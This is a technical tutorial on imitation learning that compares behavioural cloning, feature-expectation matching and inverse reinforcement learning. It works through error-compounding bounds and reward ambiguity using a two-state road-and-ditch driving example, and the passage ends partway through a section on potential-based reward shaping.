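# What imitation learning should match: the expert's reward, feature expectations, values or behaviour

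## What can an imitator copy?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the learner, learns how to act from examples given by another, the expert. The expert is often a human driver, pilot or robot operator. In the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, sees how much numerical reward each one brings, and gradually finds behaviour that collects more. People use imitation learning, which needs no reward signal, because they can often show a task more easily than they can score it.

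Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. A reward function needs a weight for each item, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could not confidently set these weights, even though they could drive competently. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating.

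The learner could take any of three things from the demonstration: the expert's actions, the long-run results of its behaviour, or its reward. To match the actions, it would copy what the driver does with the wheel at each moment. To match the long-run results, it would aim for as few collisions and as much time in the middle lane over a long drive, whether or not the individual turns agree. To use the reward, it would infer what the driver was trying to achieve and pursue that by its own means. These approaches need different tools and produce different results, and distinguishing them takes a little mathematics.

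### A world without its reward

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For imitation, Abbeel and Ng remove the reward function and write what remains as MDP\R. They still assume that a true reward exists, but the learner cannot observe it.

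A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The expert's demonstrations are a set of trajectories.

In a two-state example small enough to work out by hand, a car is either on the Road or in the Ditch, and it starts on the Road. On the Road, the action "steady" keeps it there and "swerve" puts it in the Ditch. In the Ditch, "climb" returns it to the Road and "stay" leaves it where it is. The true reward is 1 per step on the Road and 0 per step in the Ditch, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert always chooses "steady" on the Road and would choose "climb" in the Ditch. It never enters the Ditch, so its demonstrations only show it choosing "steady" on the Road.

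### Value, and the gap to close

Discounting makes a reward that arrives t steps from now count γᵗ times its face value. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total from the start:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 upwards.

If the reward at each step is at most 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning*). At γ = 0.9 the bound is 10, which the expert reaches, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A car that swerves at once and stays in the Ditch receives 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. A car that alternates between swerving and climbing is on the Road at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26.

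*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the imitation gap as the expert's value minus the learner's, both under the true reward. For the two bad drivers, the gap is 9 and 4.74. The paper sums rewards over a fixed number of steps T without discounting, so T appears in its results roughly where 1/(1−γ) would appear in discounted ones. A learner should shrink the gap but cannot compute it, because it never sees the true reward, so every imitation method is an indirect way of shrinking it.

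Another quantity, the action value Q(s, a) of a policy, is the expected discounted reward after taking a single action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the expert, Q(Road, steady) is 10. If the car swerves, it still earns 1 for the current step on the Road but ends up in the Ditch. The expert would climb straight out, so the Ditch is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Q(Road, swerve) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Similarly, Q(Ditch, climb) is 9 and Q(Ditch, stay) is 8.1. In either state, one wrong action therefore lowers the expected discounted reward by 0.9, provided the expert drives afterwards.

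Recoverability is how much the expert can lose by one wrong action before getting back on course. Swamy and colleagues take the worst case over every reward the learner considers possible, because the learner doesn't know the true one. If the Ditch had no way out, the expert would lose 9 instead of 0.9 from a single swerve.

### Describing behaviour without mentioning reward

Value depends on both the agent's behaviour and the reward for that behaviour. An imitator has evidence only about the behaviour, so it helps to write the two separately.

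The occupancy measure does this in full detail. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The value is then the sum, over all pairs, of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a). The expert's occupancy measure is 10 for (Road, steady) and 0 for the other three pairs. The car that alternates has 5.26 for (Road, swerve) and 4.74 for (Ditch, climb). Both measures sum to 10, as any policy's must at this discount, because every step visits exactly one pair. Multiplying by 1−γ turns the numbers into probabilities, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) likewise describes the occupancy measure as the distribution of state-action pairs that an agent encounters.

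A table of non-negative numbers can be an occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. For the expert on the Road, this gives 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. Syed and colleagues proved that any table that meets this condition belongs to some policy, and that division recovers the policy: π(a|s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. On the Road this gives 10/10, so the policy always chooses steady. In the Ditch it gives 0/0, so the occupancy measure doesn't show that the expert would climb. Ho and Ermon state that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, but the example shows that this is true only in states that the policy visits.

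In a large problem nobody can tabulate every pair. Abbeel and Ng use a short list of features instead, functions φ of the state with values between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just collided or whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those features:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

Now suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with weights w that the learner does not know. Then

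V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

The weights can be factored out of the sum and the expectation because they are the same at every step and on every trajectory. This argument relies only on the reward being linear in the features. With the features "on the Road" and "in the Ditch", the expert has μ = (10, 0) and the alternating car has μ = (5.26, 4.74). The true weights (1, 0) recover the values 10 and 5.26. But a learner can compare the two vectors without knowing the weights, and if its own feature expectations equal the expert's, its value equals the expert's for every w, including the true one.

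Value matching means attaining the expert's value under every reward in a given class. Swamy and colleagues state this principle in terms of moments, where a moment is the expected value of some test function under a policy's behaviour. If the learner matches the expert on every test function in a class that contains the true reward, the imitation gap is zero. Each entry of μ is one such moment. Syed and colleagues point out that with one indicator feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. This is the extreme case, because the class then contains every possible reward and the learner has the most to match.

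### Actions, results or reward

An imitator can copy the expert's actions through behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action from the state, using the states in the demonstrations. ALVINN, an early self-driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to map camera images to steering commands. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that it drove across North America. In the two-state world, cloning yields "steady" on the Road. It doesn't determine an action for the Ditch, where the learner does whatever the training procedure happens to produce.

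A learner that copies long-run results has to run its policy and observe them. Suppose it starts with a bad policy that always swerves. If it then stays in the Ditch, its feature expectations are (1, 9). If it climbs out, they are (5.26, 4.74), which is closer to the expert's (10, 0). By this measure, climbing is better than staying, even though no demonstration contains a climb, and not swerving is better still.

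Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the expert's reward. If the learner concludes that being on the Road is good, and it knows how the car moves, it can work out that it should climb. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert do it. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited. A learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route.

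| What the learner copies | What it needs | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, in the recorded states | Demonstrations only | A policy |
| Actions, in states the learner itself reaches | The environment, and an expert who answers queries there | A policy |
| Long-run results | Demonstrations, and the environment or a simulator | A policy |
| Reward | Demonstrations, and usually a model of how actions change the state | A reward function, which still needs optimising |

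The queries in the table cover states that are missing from the demonstrations. Somebody puts the car in the Ditch and asks the expert what it would do, and the expert replies "climb". This takes a lot of work, since a person has to label the states that the learner keeps producing, and it isn't possible in the many applications that have only old recordings. Without these queries, a cloned policy can make a small mistake, reach a state it hasn't seen, and then make a worse mistake.

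Matching results does not require such an expert, and Abbeel and Ng's version does not even require the expert's actions, because the features depend on states. The learner estimates μ by averaging the discounted feature totals over recorded state trajectories. However, the method assumes access to a reinforcement learning algorithm that can find a good policy for any reward the method generates, and it runs that algorithm repeatedly.

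A recovered reward is the only product in the table that remains useful when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over and may only need extending to new states. Ho and Ermon object that a learned cost (a reward with the sign flipped) explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't directly specify how to act, so they question learning one when only a policy is wanted. Both points seem right, since the case for recovering a reward depends on having a use for it beyond producing the first policy. It also depends on recovering the right reward, and many rewards fit the same behaviour, including the one that is zero everywhere.

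### Labels that mislead

Most textbooks divide the field into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which leaves no obvious place for methods that match results. Abbeel and Ng's method is the best-known example. Their paper has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title, and one step of the algorithm does guess at a reward. But they say outright that the method does not necessarily recover the true reward, and that its guarantee depends only on approximately matching the expert's feature expectations. Judged by that guarantee, the method copies results. More than twenty years later, Gammelli and colleagues still classify it as IRL, although they remark a few lines away that matching the feature expectations suffices.

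Ho and Ermon's method trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure. Osa and colleagues list it under behavioural cloning in a table near the start of their survey, but under IRL in a later chapter. They recognise the problem and treat "what should be matched between the expert and the learner?" as a separate question, observing that both behavioural cloning and IRL methods use feature matching.

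Other terms also vary between authors. Osa and colleagues treat "inverse optimal control" as another name for IRL, whereas Arora and Doshi use it for learning a map from states to actions, without needing to recover a reward. Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" as a synonym for imitation learning in general. Syed and colleagues use it in a narrower and more useful sense, to mean finding a policy at least as good as the expert's under the unknown reward, though the two policies can look very different.

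"State-action distribution" is the term most likely to confuse readers, because it is used in two senses. Osa and colleagues warn that it describes only short-term behaviour, so matching it can leave long-term behaviour mismatched. They have in mind supervised learning on the expert's data, where the states are the expert's whatever the learner does. Ho and Ermon's method also matches a state-action distribution, but theirs is an occupancy measure, which counts the states that the learner's own actions lead to. For example, a car that agrees with the expert on nine Road steps out of ten, and stays put once it is in the Ditch, spends nearly half its discounted time in the Ditch.

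## What happens when only the expert's actions are copied?

Behavioural cloning usually fits its policy by maximum likelihood: among the available policies, the learner picks the one that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. A policy π produces the trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … with probability

Pr(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × Pr(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions don't contain π, so they don't affect which policy is chosen. The learner therefore only has to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the recorded pairs. Equivalently, it minimises the total logarithmic loss, −log π(aₜ|sₜ), over those pairs. The loss on a pair is zero when the policy gives the expert's action probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

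Cloning needs no simulator because the transition probabilities drop out of the comparison, which doesn't involve the reward either. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire assume only that the reward is bounded, not that it is linear in known features.

If the states are few enough to tabulate, the best fit repeats the expert's action frequencies in each recorded state. In the two-state world, the fitted policy always chooses "steady" on the Road and drives as well as the expert forever. It can do worse only if the fit is imperfect, for example because the network's training stopped too early or the camera makes two different situations look alike. Suppose such a flaw makes the learner swerve one time in twenty.

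### One error rate, two outcomes

The learner's value depends on what it does in the Ditch, where it has no demonstrations. The expert's value from the Road is 10. If the learner stays in the Ditch, its value from the Road satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V = 1/0.145, or about 6.90, and the imitation gap is 3.10. It spends 69% of its discounted time on the Road. If it climbs out at once, V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 0.9V), so V is about 9.57 and the gap is 0.43.

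Both learners have an error rate of 5% on the demonstrated states. Testing them on more of the expert's driving would not distinguish them, because the expert is never in the Ditch.

Their error rates differ on the states they reach themselves. The learner that stays is wrong on 5% of its Road steps and all of its Ditch steps, or 34.5% of its discounted time. The learner that climbs is wrong for 4.8% of its discounted time. Each wrong action loses 0.9 in this world, and the discounted steps add up to 10, so the predicted gaps are 10 × 0.345 × 0.9 = 3.10 and 10 × 0.048 × 0.9 = 0.43, which match the actual gaps exactly. The error rate on the learner's own states therefore determines the gap here, but cloning never measures it. Machine learning researchers call the mismatch between the states in training and the states in use "covariate shift".

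### Why the gap can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how bad this can get on longer tasks. To derive their bound, let an episode last T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. Let eₜ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step t in the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of eₜ over the T steps.

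Until the first disagreement, the clone is exactly where the expert would be. The first disagreement falls at step t with probability at most eₜ. In the worst case the clone then collects nothing for the rest of the episode, which costs at most T. Adding up over the steps gives

gap ≤ T × (e₁ + … + e_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts what the mistake can cost. With the same 5% swerve and no discounting, the two learners lose the following amounts:

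| Steps T | Lost if it stays in the Ditch | Lost if it climbs at once | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 20 | 7.17 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 40 | 22.57 | 1.86 | 80 |

Doubling the episode from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the first learner's loss by 3.6 and roughly doubles the second's. The first learner's loss grows more slowly at 40 steps because it has little reward left to lose. By then the bound exceeds the total available reward, so it no longer tells us anything about the loss.

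The T²ε rate cannot be improved in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. Its formula describes a predictor that takes its own last output as input, so one error leaves it wrong until a second error happens to correct it. With an error rate of 1% on correct inputs, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

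The same paper also proves a bound that can be tighter, uTε. Here u is the recoverability of the problem, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. In the proof, the learner drives for the first few steps and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes only one action, so it loses at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree on that action. After T such moves the learner is driving the whole way, which gives the bound. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is. If it can't, u may be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T² again.

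Cloning is not always safe, even where mistakes are recoverable. In uTε, ε is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself. The Ditch is equally recoverable for both learners in the table, yet one of them stays there. The expert's ability to recover helps only if the learner has it too, and an expert that never slips doesn't demonstrate it. DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues propose, collects the expert's actions in the states the learner reaches. The later comparison of rewards and action values covers this method.

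### Experts that randomise

Ross and Bagnell assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Syed and Schapire, working at the same time, dropped that assumption. They treat cloning as classification, with states as the inputs and actions as the labels, and suppose that the learner ends up with a deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert's action with probability at most ε at every step. They prove that

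V(learner) ≥ V(expert) − 2√ε × T² × Rmax,

where Rmax is the largest reward a state can give. A square root is bad news when ε is small. Halving the guaranteed loss requires an error rate four times lower.

The square root comes from a trade-off in the proof. An error rate of ε can mean that the expert occasionally disagrees with the clone in many states, or that it disagrees completely in a few. Syed and Schapire separate these cases with a threshold ε₁. States where the expert picks the clone's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁ contribute a loss of at most ε₁T²Rmax. The other states make up a share of at most ε/ε₁ and contribute at most (ε/ε₁)T²Rmax. The sum is smallest at ε₁ = √ε, which gives the 2√ε.

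Syed and Schapire prove a second bound: if the expert's policy falls short of the best possible value by Δ, the loss is at most 4εT³Rmax + Δ. They conclude that good experts are easier to imitate, because this bound depends on the error rate ε rather than on its square root, as the first did. They give the example of an optimal expert that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions. A deterministic clone fails to match the expert's action half the time but achieves the same value.

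The illustration is sound, but the bound doesn't need the square root. In at least 1 − Tε of its episodes, the expert happens to take the clone's action at every step. The deterministic clone produces each of these episodes at least as often as the expert does, so it can lose only what the expert earns in the remaining episodes. That loss is at most Tε × T × Rmax, or εT²Rmax, whether or not the expert is random. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also gives a linear rate for random experts. With T = 10, rewards of at most 1 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the loss is at most 2 out of 10 under the original bound, 0.4 plus Δ under the bound for good experts, and 0.01 under the direct argument. Comparing the first two bounds therefore doesn't show that a good expert needs fewer demonstrations.

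If an expert chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, a deterministic clone has an error rate of one half, however much data it is trained on. Maximum likelihood produces the more natural clone, which also tosses a coin.

### Counting demonstrations instead of errors

All of these bounds take an error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start instead from the number of demonstrations and find that with the logarithmic loss the dependence on the horizon can disappear. Their result requires the expert's policy to be among those the learner can represent, the policy class to have limited complexity, and the total reward of an episode to stay within a fixed range.

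A simple case shows how this can be true. Suppose that there are M candidate policies, all deterministic, and that the expert is one of them. The learner watches n episodes and keeps any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a share δ of episodes survives all n with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). With 95% probability, then, no survivor has a δ above ln(20M)/n. Each departure costs at most R, the largest total reward of an episode, so

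gap ≤ R × ln(20M)/n.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps in an episode. With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The logarithmic loss extends this reasoning to candidates that randomise, because its sum over an episode measures how improbable the whole episode is. A driver that swerves at one step in twenty has a 60% chance of completing 10 steps without swerving, but only a 0.6% chance of completing 100, so a single long demonstration is nearly enough to rule it out. Longer episodes make the flaw both more harmful and easier to detect. After n episodes of T steps, the per-step swerve probabilities that remain plausible are of the order of 1/(nT), so the chance of swerving at some point in a new episode is of the order of 1/n.

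This also explains why Foster, Block and Misra don't contradict Ross and Bagnell. Ross and Bagnell hold ε fixed as T grows, while Foster, Block and Misra hold n fixed, so ε shrinks as T grows. If ε is about 1/(nT), the old bound T²ε becomes T/n, which is linear in T. The remaining factor of T appears only because the total reward can grow with T when each step gives a reward of up to 1. In a task that gives a single reward for success, R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on T.

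The new result doesn't reassure somebody whose trained policy has a measured error rate of 5%, because it is about how much data would have lowered that rate.

### Where the square survives

Rajaraman and colleagues also measure loss against the number of demonstrations, and they do find that it can grow with the square of the episode length T. With |S| states and N demonstrated episodes, for every learner there is some problem on which its expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/N. Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. When the expert randomises, copying its recorded action frequencies increases the rate by only a factor of log N, regardless of the number of actions.

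The squared dependence on the horizon T comes from experts whose rule may change from one time step to the next. If an expert reaches some state in a share p of episodes, the probability that this state is absent from all N demonstrations and then appears in the next episode is p(1 − p)^N, which is always below 1/N. When the expert follows one fixed rule, the clone has |S| entries to learn, one for each state. It therefore meets an unfamiliar entry in at most |S|/N of its episodes, and its loss is at most |S|T/N. When the expert has a separate rule for every step, there are |S| × T entries, and the loss can reach |S|T²/N. The class of policies then grows with the horizon, so it fails Foster, Block and Misra's condition on its complexity.

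The lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. Some states won't come up in N episodes, and in those the learner knows neither the expert's choice nor where each action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that querying the expert can't improve on cloning in the worst case. The two-state world is far from the worst case, though, because one question asked in the Ditch would solve the problem. Their result still allows queries to have a large advantage wherever mistakes are recoverable.

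Knowing how the environment responds to actions reduces the worst-case loss. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues propose Mimic-MD, which copies the expert in every recorded state and, in the rest, chooses actions that bring the learner's distribution of states close to the expert's. Its loss is at most on the order of the smaller of |S|T^(3/2)/N and T√(|S|/N). With 100 states (|S|), 100 steps (T) and 100,000 demonstrations (N), and ignoring constant factors, cloning may lose 10 out of a possible 100, and Mimic-MD at most 1. No method can guarantee a loss below about 0.1, even when the transitions are known.

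Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning from a single demonstration loses nothing on Ross and Bagnell's original example. The example shows how badly a policy with error rate ε may perform, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. The same is true of the swerving car, since a table fitted to one demonstration would never swerve.

### Experts the learner cannot represent

That escape requires a policy class that contains the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses the term "misspecification error" for the error that remains when the class doesn't contain it, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove. Much of the earlier theory assumes that the class contains the expert's policy, but this assumption can easily fail in practice. For example, a human driver may brake for a siren, and a policy that sees only camera images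 can't reproduce that rule.

In the two-state world, suppose that every available policy swerves at least 5% of the time. Maximum likelihood then picks 5% whether it has one demonstration or a million, so the losses in the table above remain however much data is added. The learner will need to climb, but it can't learn how from the data of an expert that stays on the Road.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines whether a better objective could prevent errors from growing in this setting. It covers cloning in general, including the special case of next-token prediction, which is used to train language models. The demonstrations contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computation to avoid this growth in principle. Algorithms that run in reasonable time can improve on the plain logarithmic loss, but only up to a limit. The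 paper also cites a growing body of experiments suggesting that errors compound in practice because of misspecification. If so, the classical warning about cloning remains useful, but the reason for it is the learner's inability to represent the expert rather than the length of the task.

### Steering angles instead of choices

Every argument so far relies on the clone agreeing with the expert exactly for a while. That makes sense for a choice between "steady" and "swerve", but a steering angle is a real number, so a clone will be slightly off at every step, starting with the first. The result then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose the clone's steering error moves the car 1 mm further off course at each step. If each step also shrinks the existing deviation by a tenth, the car never ends up more than 1 cm off, but if each step enlarges it by a tenth, the car is almost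 1.2 metres off after 50 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the expert is smooth and deterministic, the dynamics are stable, and the clone has a similarly simple form. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Stability of the system and the expert isn't enough because the clone also has to react correctly to small deviations, and recordings of an expert that never deviates don't show how. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth. Inferring a reward from the same recordings wouldn't avoid it either, unless the learner could also interact with the environment.

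The paper also offers two remedies that use only recorded data, at least for stable systems. According to its evidence, more elaborate policy representations can reduce the compounding. Plain cloning also avoids the problem if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. An expert that wobbles a little and corrects itself leaves a record of the corrections. In the two-state world, a single demonstration in which the expert slides into the Ditch and climbs out would show the learner how to recover, which no number of perfect drives would do.

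## Why does behaviour not determine the reward?

IRL is the search for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes exactly which rewards do this for a given policy. There are always many, and some are useless. The paper calls this problem degeneracy and treats it as a key issue in every version of IRL it covers.

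### The rewards that fit

In the easiest case, the expert is optimal, and the learner knows what the expert would do in every state and how every action changes the state. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state.

Let P_expert be the matrix whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts there. The expert's values, listed state by state as V, satisfy

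V = R + γ P_expert V,

which is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_expert)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, in any state, for an agent that follows the policy afterwards. In state s, the expert's own action is worth R(s) + γ(P_expert V)(s), and another action a is worth R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s). The reward R(s) is the same in both because it doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels, and so does γ. What remains is that the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

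(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)^(-1) R ≥ 0, for every other action a.

Each state gives one inequality for every action the expert rejects there. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies all of them, because every action then leads to equally valuable states. If two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Adding inequalities can shrink the set of rewards that satisfy them all but can never reduce it to a single reward.

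In the two-state world, the expert's action always leads to the Road, and the alternative (swerving or staying) always leads to the Ditch. With rewards r_Road and r_Ditch, the expert's values are

V(Road) = r_Road / (1 − 0.9) = 10 r_Road

V(Ditch) = r_Ditch + 0.9 × 10 r_Road = r_Ditch + 9 r_Road.

In both states the condition is V(Road) ≥ V(Ditch), and the difference between the two values is r_Road − r_Ditch. Every reward with r_Road ≥ r_Ditch therefore satisfies this condition, including the true reward (1, 0) as well as (5, 0), (−3, −7) and (0, 0). Under (0, 0), every policy is optimal, even staying in the Ditch forever. A learner that inferred this reward would fit the demonstrations perfectly but have no reason to stay on the Road.

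Replacing "at least" with "more than" rules out constant rewards. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the expert's policy is then the only optimal one. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the stronger assumption that some reward satisfies every inequality by a fixed positive margin. This assumption fails if two actions in some state have identical effects, because no reward that depends only on the state can make one action strictly better than the other.

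### Choosing one by linear programming

Ng and Russell's remedy is to look for the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two preferences behind their method. One favours a large gap between the expert's action and the next best. The other favours small rewards, and it measures size by the sum of absolute values, which tends to leave only a few states with a non-zero reward. A coefficient λ sets the balance between them:

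maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)^(-1) R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the minimum runs over the actions the expert rejects. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed a fixed bound in size. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double both terms, so the best score would be either zero or unlimited. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) turns this into a standard linear programme by introducing an extra variable for each state to stand for the smallest gap there. Ordinary solvers handle such problems efficiently.

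In the two-state world, the gap is r_Road − r_Ditch in each state, so with rewards bounded by 1 the programme maximises

2(r_Road − r_Ditch) − λ(|r_Road| + |r_Ditch|).

Raising r_Road from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the gap and λ to the penalty, and so does lowering r_Ditch from 0 to −1. The programme therefore returns (1, −1) when λ is below 2. When λ is above 2, it returns (0, 0), the reward it was supposed to avoid. At exactly 2, these two rewards and all those between them score equally. The threshold is 2 because the formula compares the values of the next states. Comparing action values instead would add a factor of γ and lower the threshold to 1.8.

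The answer (1, −1) is the true reward (1, 0) doubled, minus 1 in each state, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. With two states and a reward that depends only on the state, every non-constant answer is as good as the true reward, so this example makes the method look better than it is.

A third state changes this. Suppose that the car can also pull into a Lay-by, from which the expert would drive straight back onto the Road. The condition now requires r_Road to be at least as large as r_Ditch and r_Lay-by, but it doesn't order the Ditch and the Lay-by. An expert who finds the Lay-by almost as good as the Road behaves exactly like one who finds it as bad as the Ditch. The linear programme gives the same answer for both:

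| λ | Reward returned (Road, Ditch, Lay-by) |
|---|---|
| below 1.5 | (1, −1, −1) |
| between 1.5 and 3 | (1, 0, 0) |
| above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

The demonstrations give no support to the conclusion that the Lay-by is as bad as the Ditch. That conclusion comes from the objective, which favours low rewards for every state the expert avoids. The optimality condition already contains everything that the expert's policy implies about the reward. The objective only ranks the rewards that satisfy this condition, so the remedy adds a preference but no evidence. If the Road were closed, a learner using the returned reward would be indifferent between the Lay-by and the Ditch.

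A preference for rewards on few states can still be a good one. It suits one of Ng and Russell's test problems, a grid with a reward on a single square. The Gradient reproduces their plots, in which a larger λ gives a simpler reward. The preference suits driving less well, since a driver weighs many things at once.

### Larger problems and recorded drives

For large problems, Ng and Russell use rewards that are weighted sums of known features. There may be no useful weights that make the expert exactly optimal. According to Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this version checks the optimality condition on a sample of states and allows violations, but counts each one double in the objective.

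The last version starts from recorded trajectories instead of the full policy. The learner begins with an arbitrary policy as the first rival and chooses the weights that make the expert's value exceed the rival's by the most. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals, and repeats. In the two-state world, a first rival that swerves and stays in the Ditch has feature expectations (1, 9), while the expert has (10, 0). Weights of (1, −1) give the largest difference in value, 18, and the best policy for them drives steadily, as the expert does.

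This comparison uses values from the starting state, so it ignores what a policy would do in states it never reaches. The linear programme in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, maximises the gap in value from the starting state between the expert's policy and the second-best policy, instead of adding up gaps between actions. In the two-state world, one rival policy drives steadily but would stay in the Ditch if it ever got there. Its value from the Road equals the expert's under every reward, so the gap is never above zero, and any positive λ makes the zero reward optimal.

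Margins are still used. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a version that sets a target gap of at least 1 between the expert's action and every other action, but allows smaller gaps. The zero reward then falls short of the target by 1 everywhere. The number 1 is a convention that fixes the scale of the reward, which could not be determined from the expert's behaviour anyway.

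### Differences that don't matter, and some that do

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes every policy's value by the same factor, so it can't change which policy is best. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's value, so it can't change the best policy either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) follow Amin and Singh in calling this kind of ambiguity "representational" and consider it unproblematic.

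A reward that consists only of a constant keeps none of the expert's preferences, unlike the true reward plus a constant, which keeps them all. Fixing the scale doesn't exclude constant rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out a reward that is zero everywhere but still allows one spread equally over all state-action pairs. Adding a constant to the true reward can also change the best policy if the agent can end the task. If the car could stop driving for good and collect nothing more, subtracting 2 from every reward would turn each step on the Road from a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, and the best policy would be to stop at once.

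Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and badly chosen extras can teach it the wrong behaviour. Their method assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional

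γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Give the Road a potential of 0 and the Ditch a potential of 5. The four actions then earn the following:

| Action | True reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Swerve | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Climb | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

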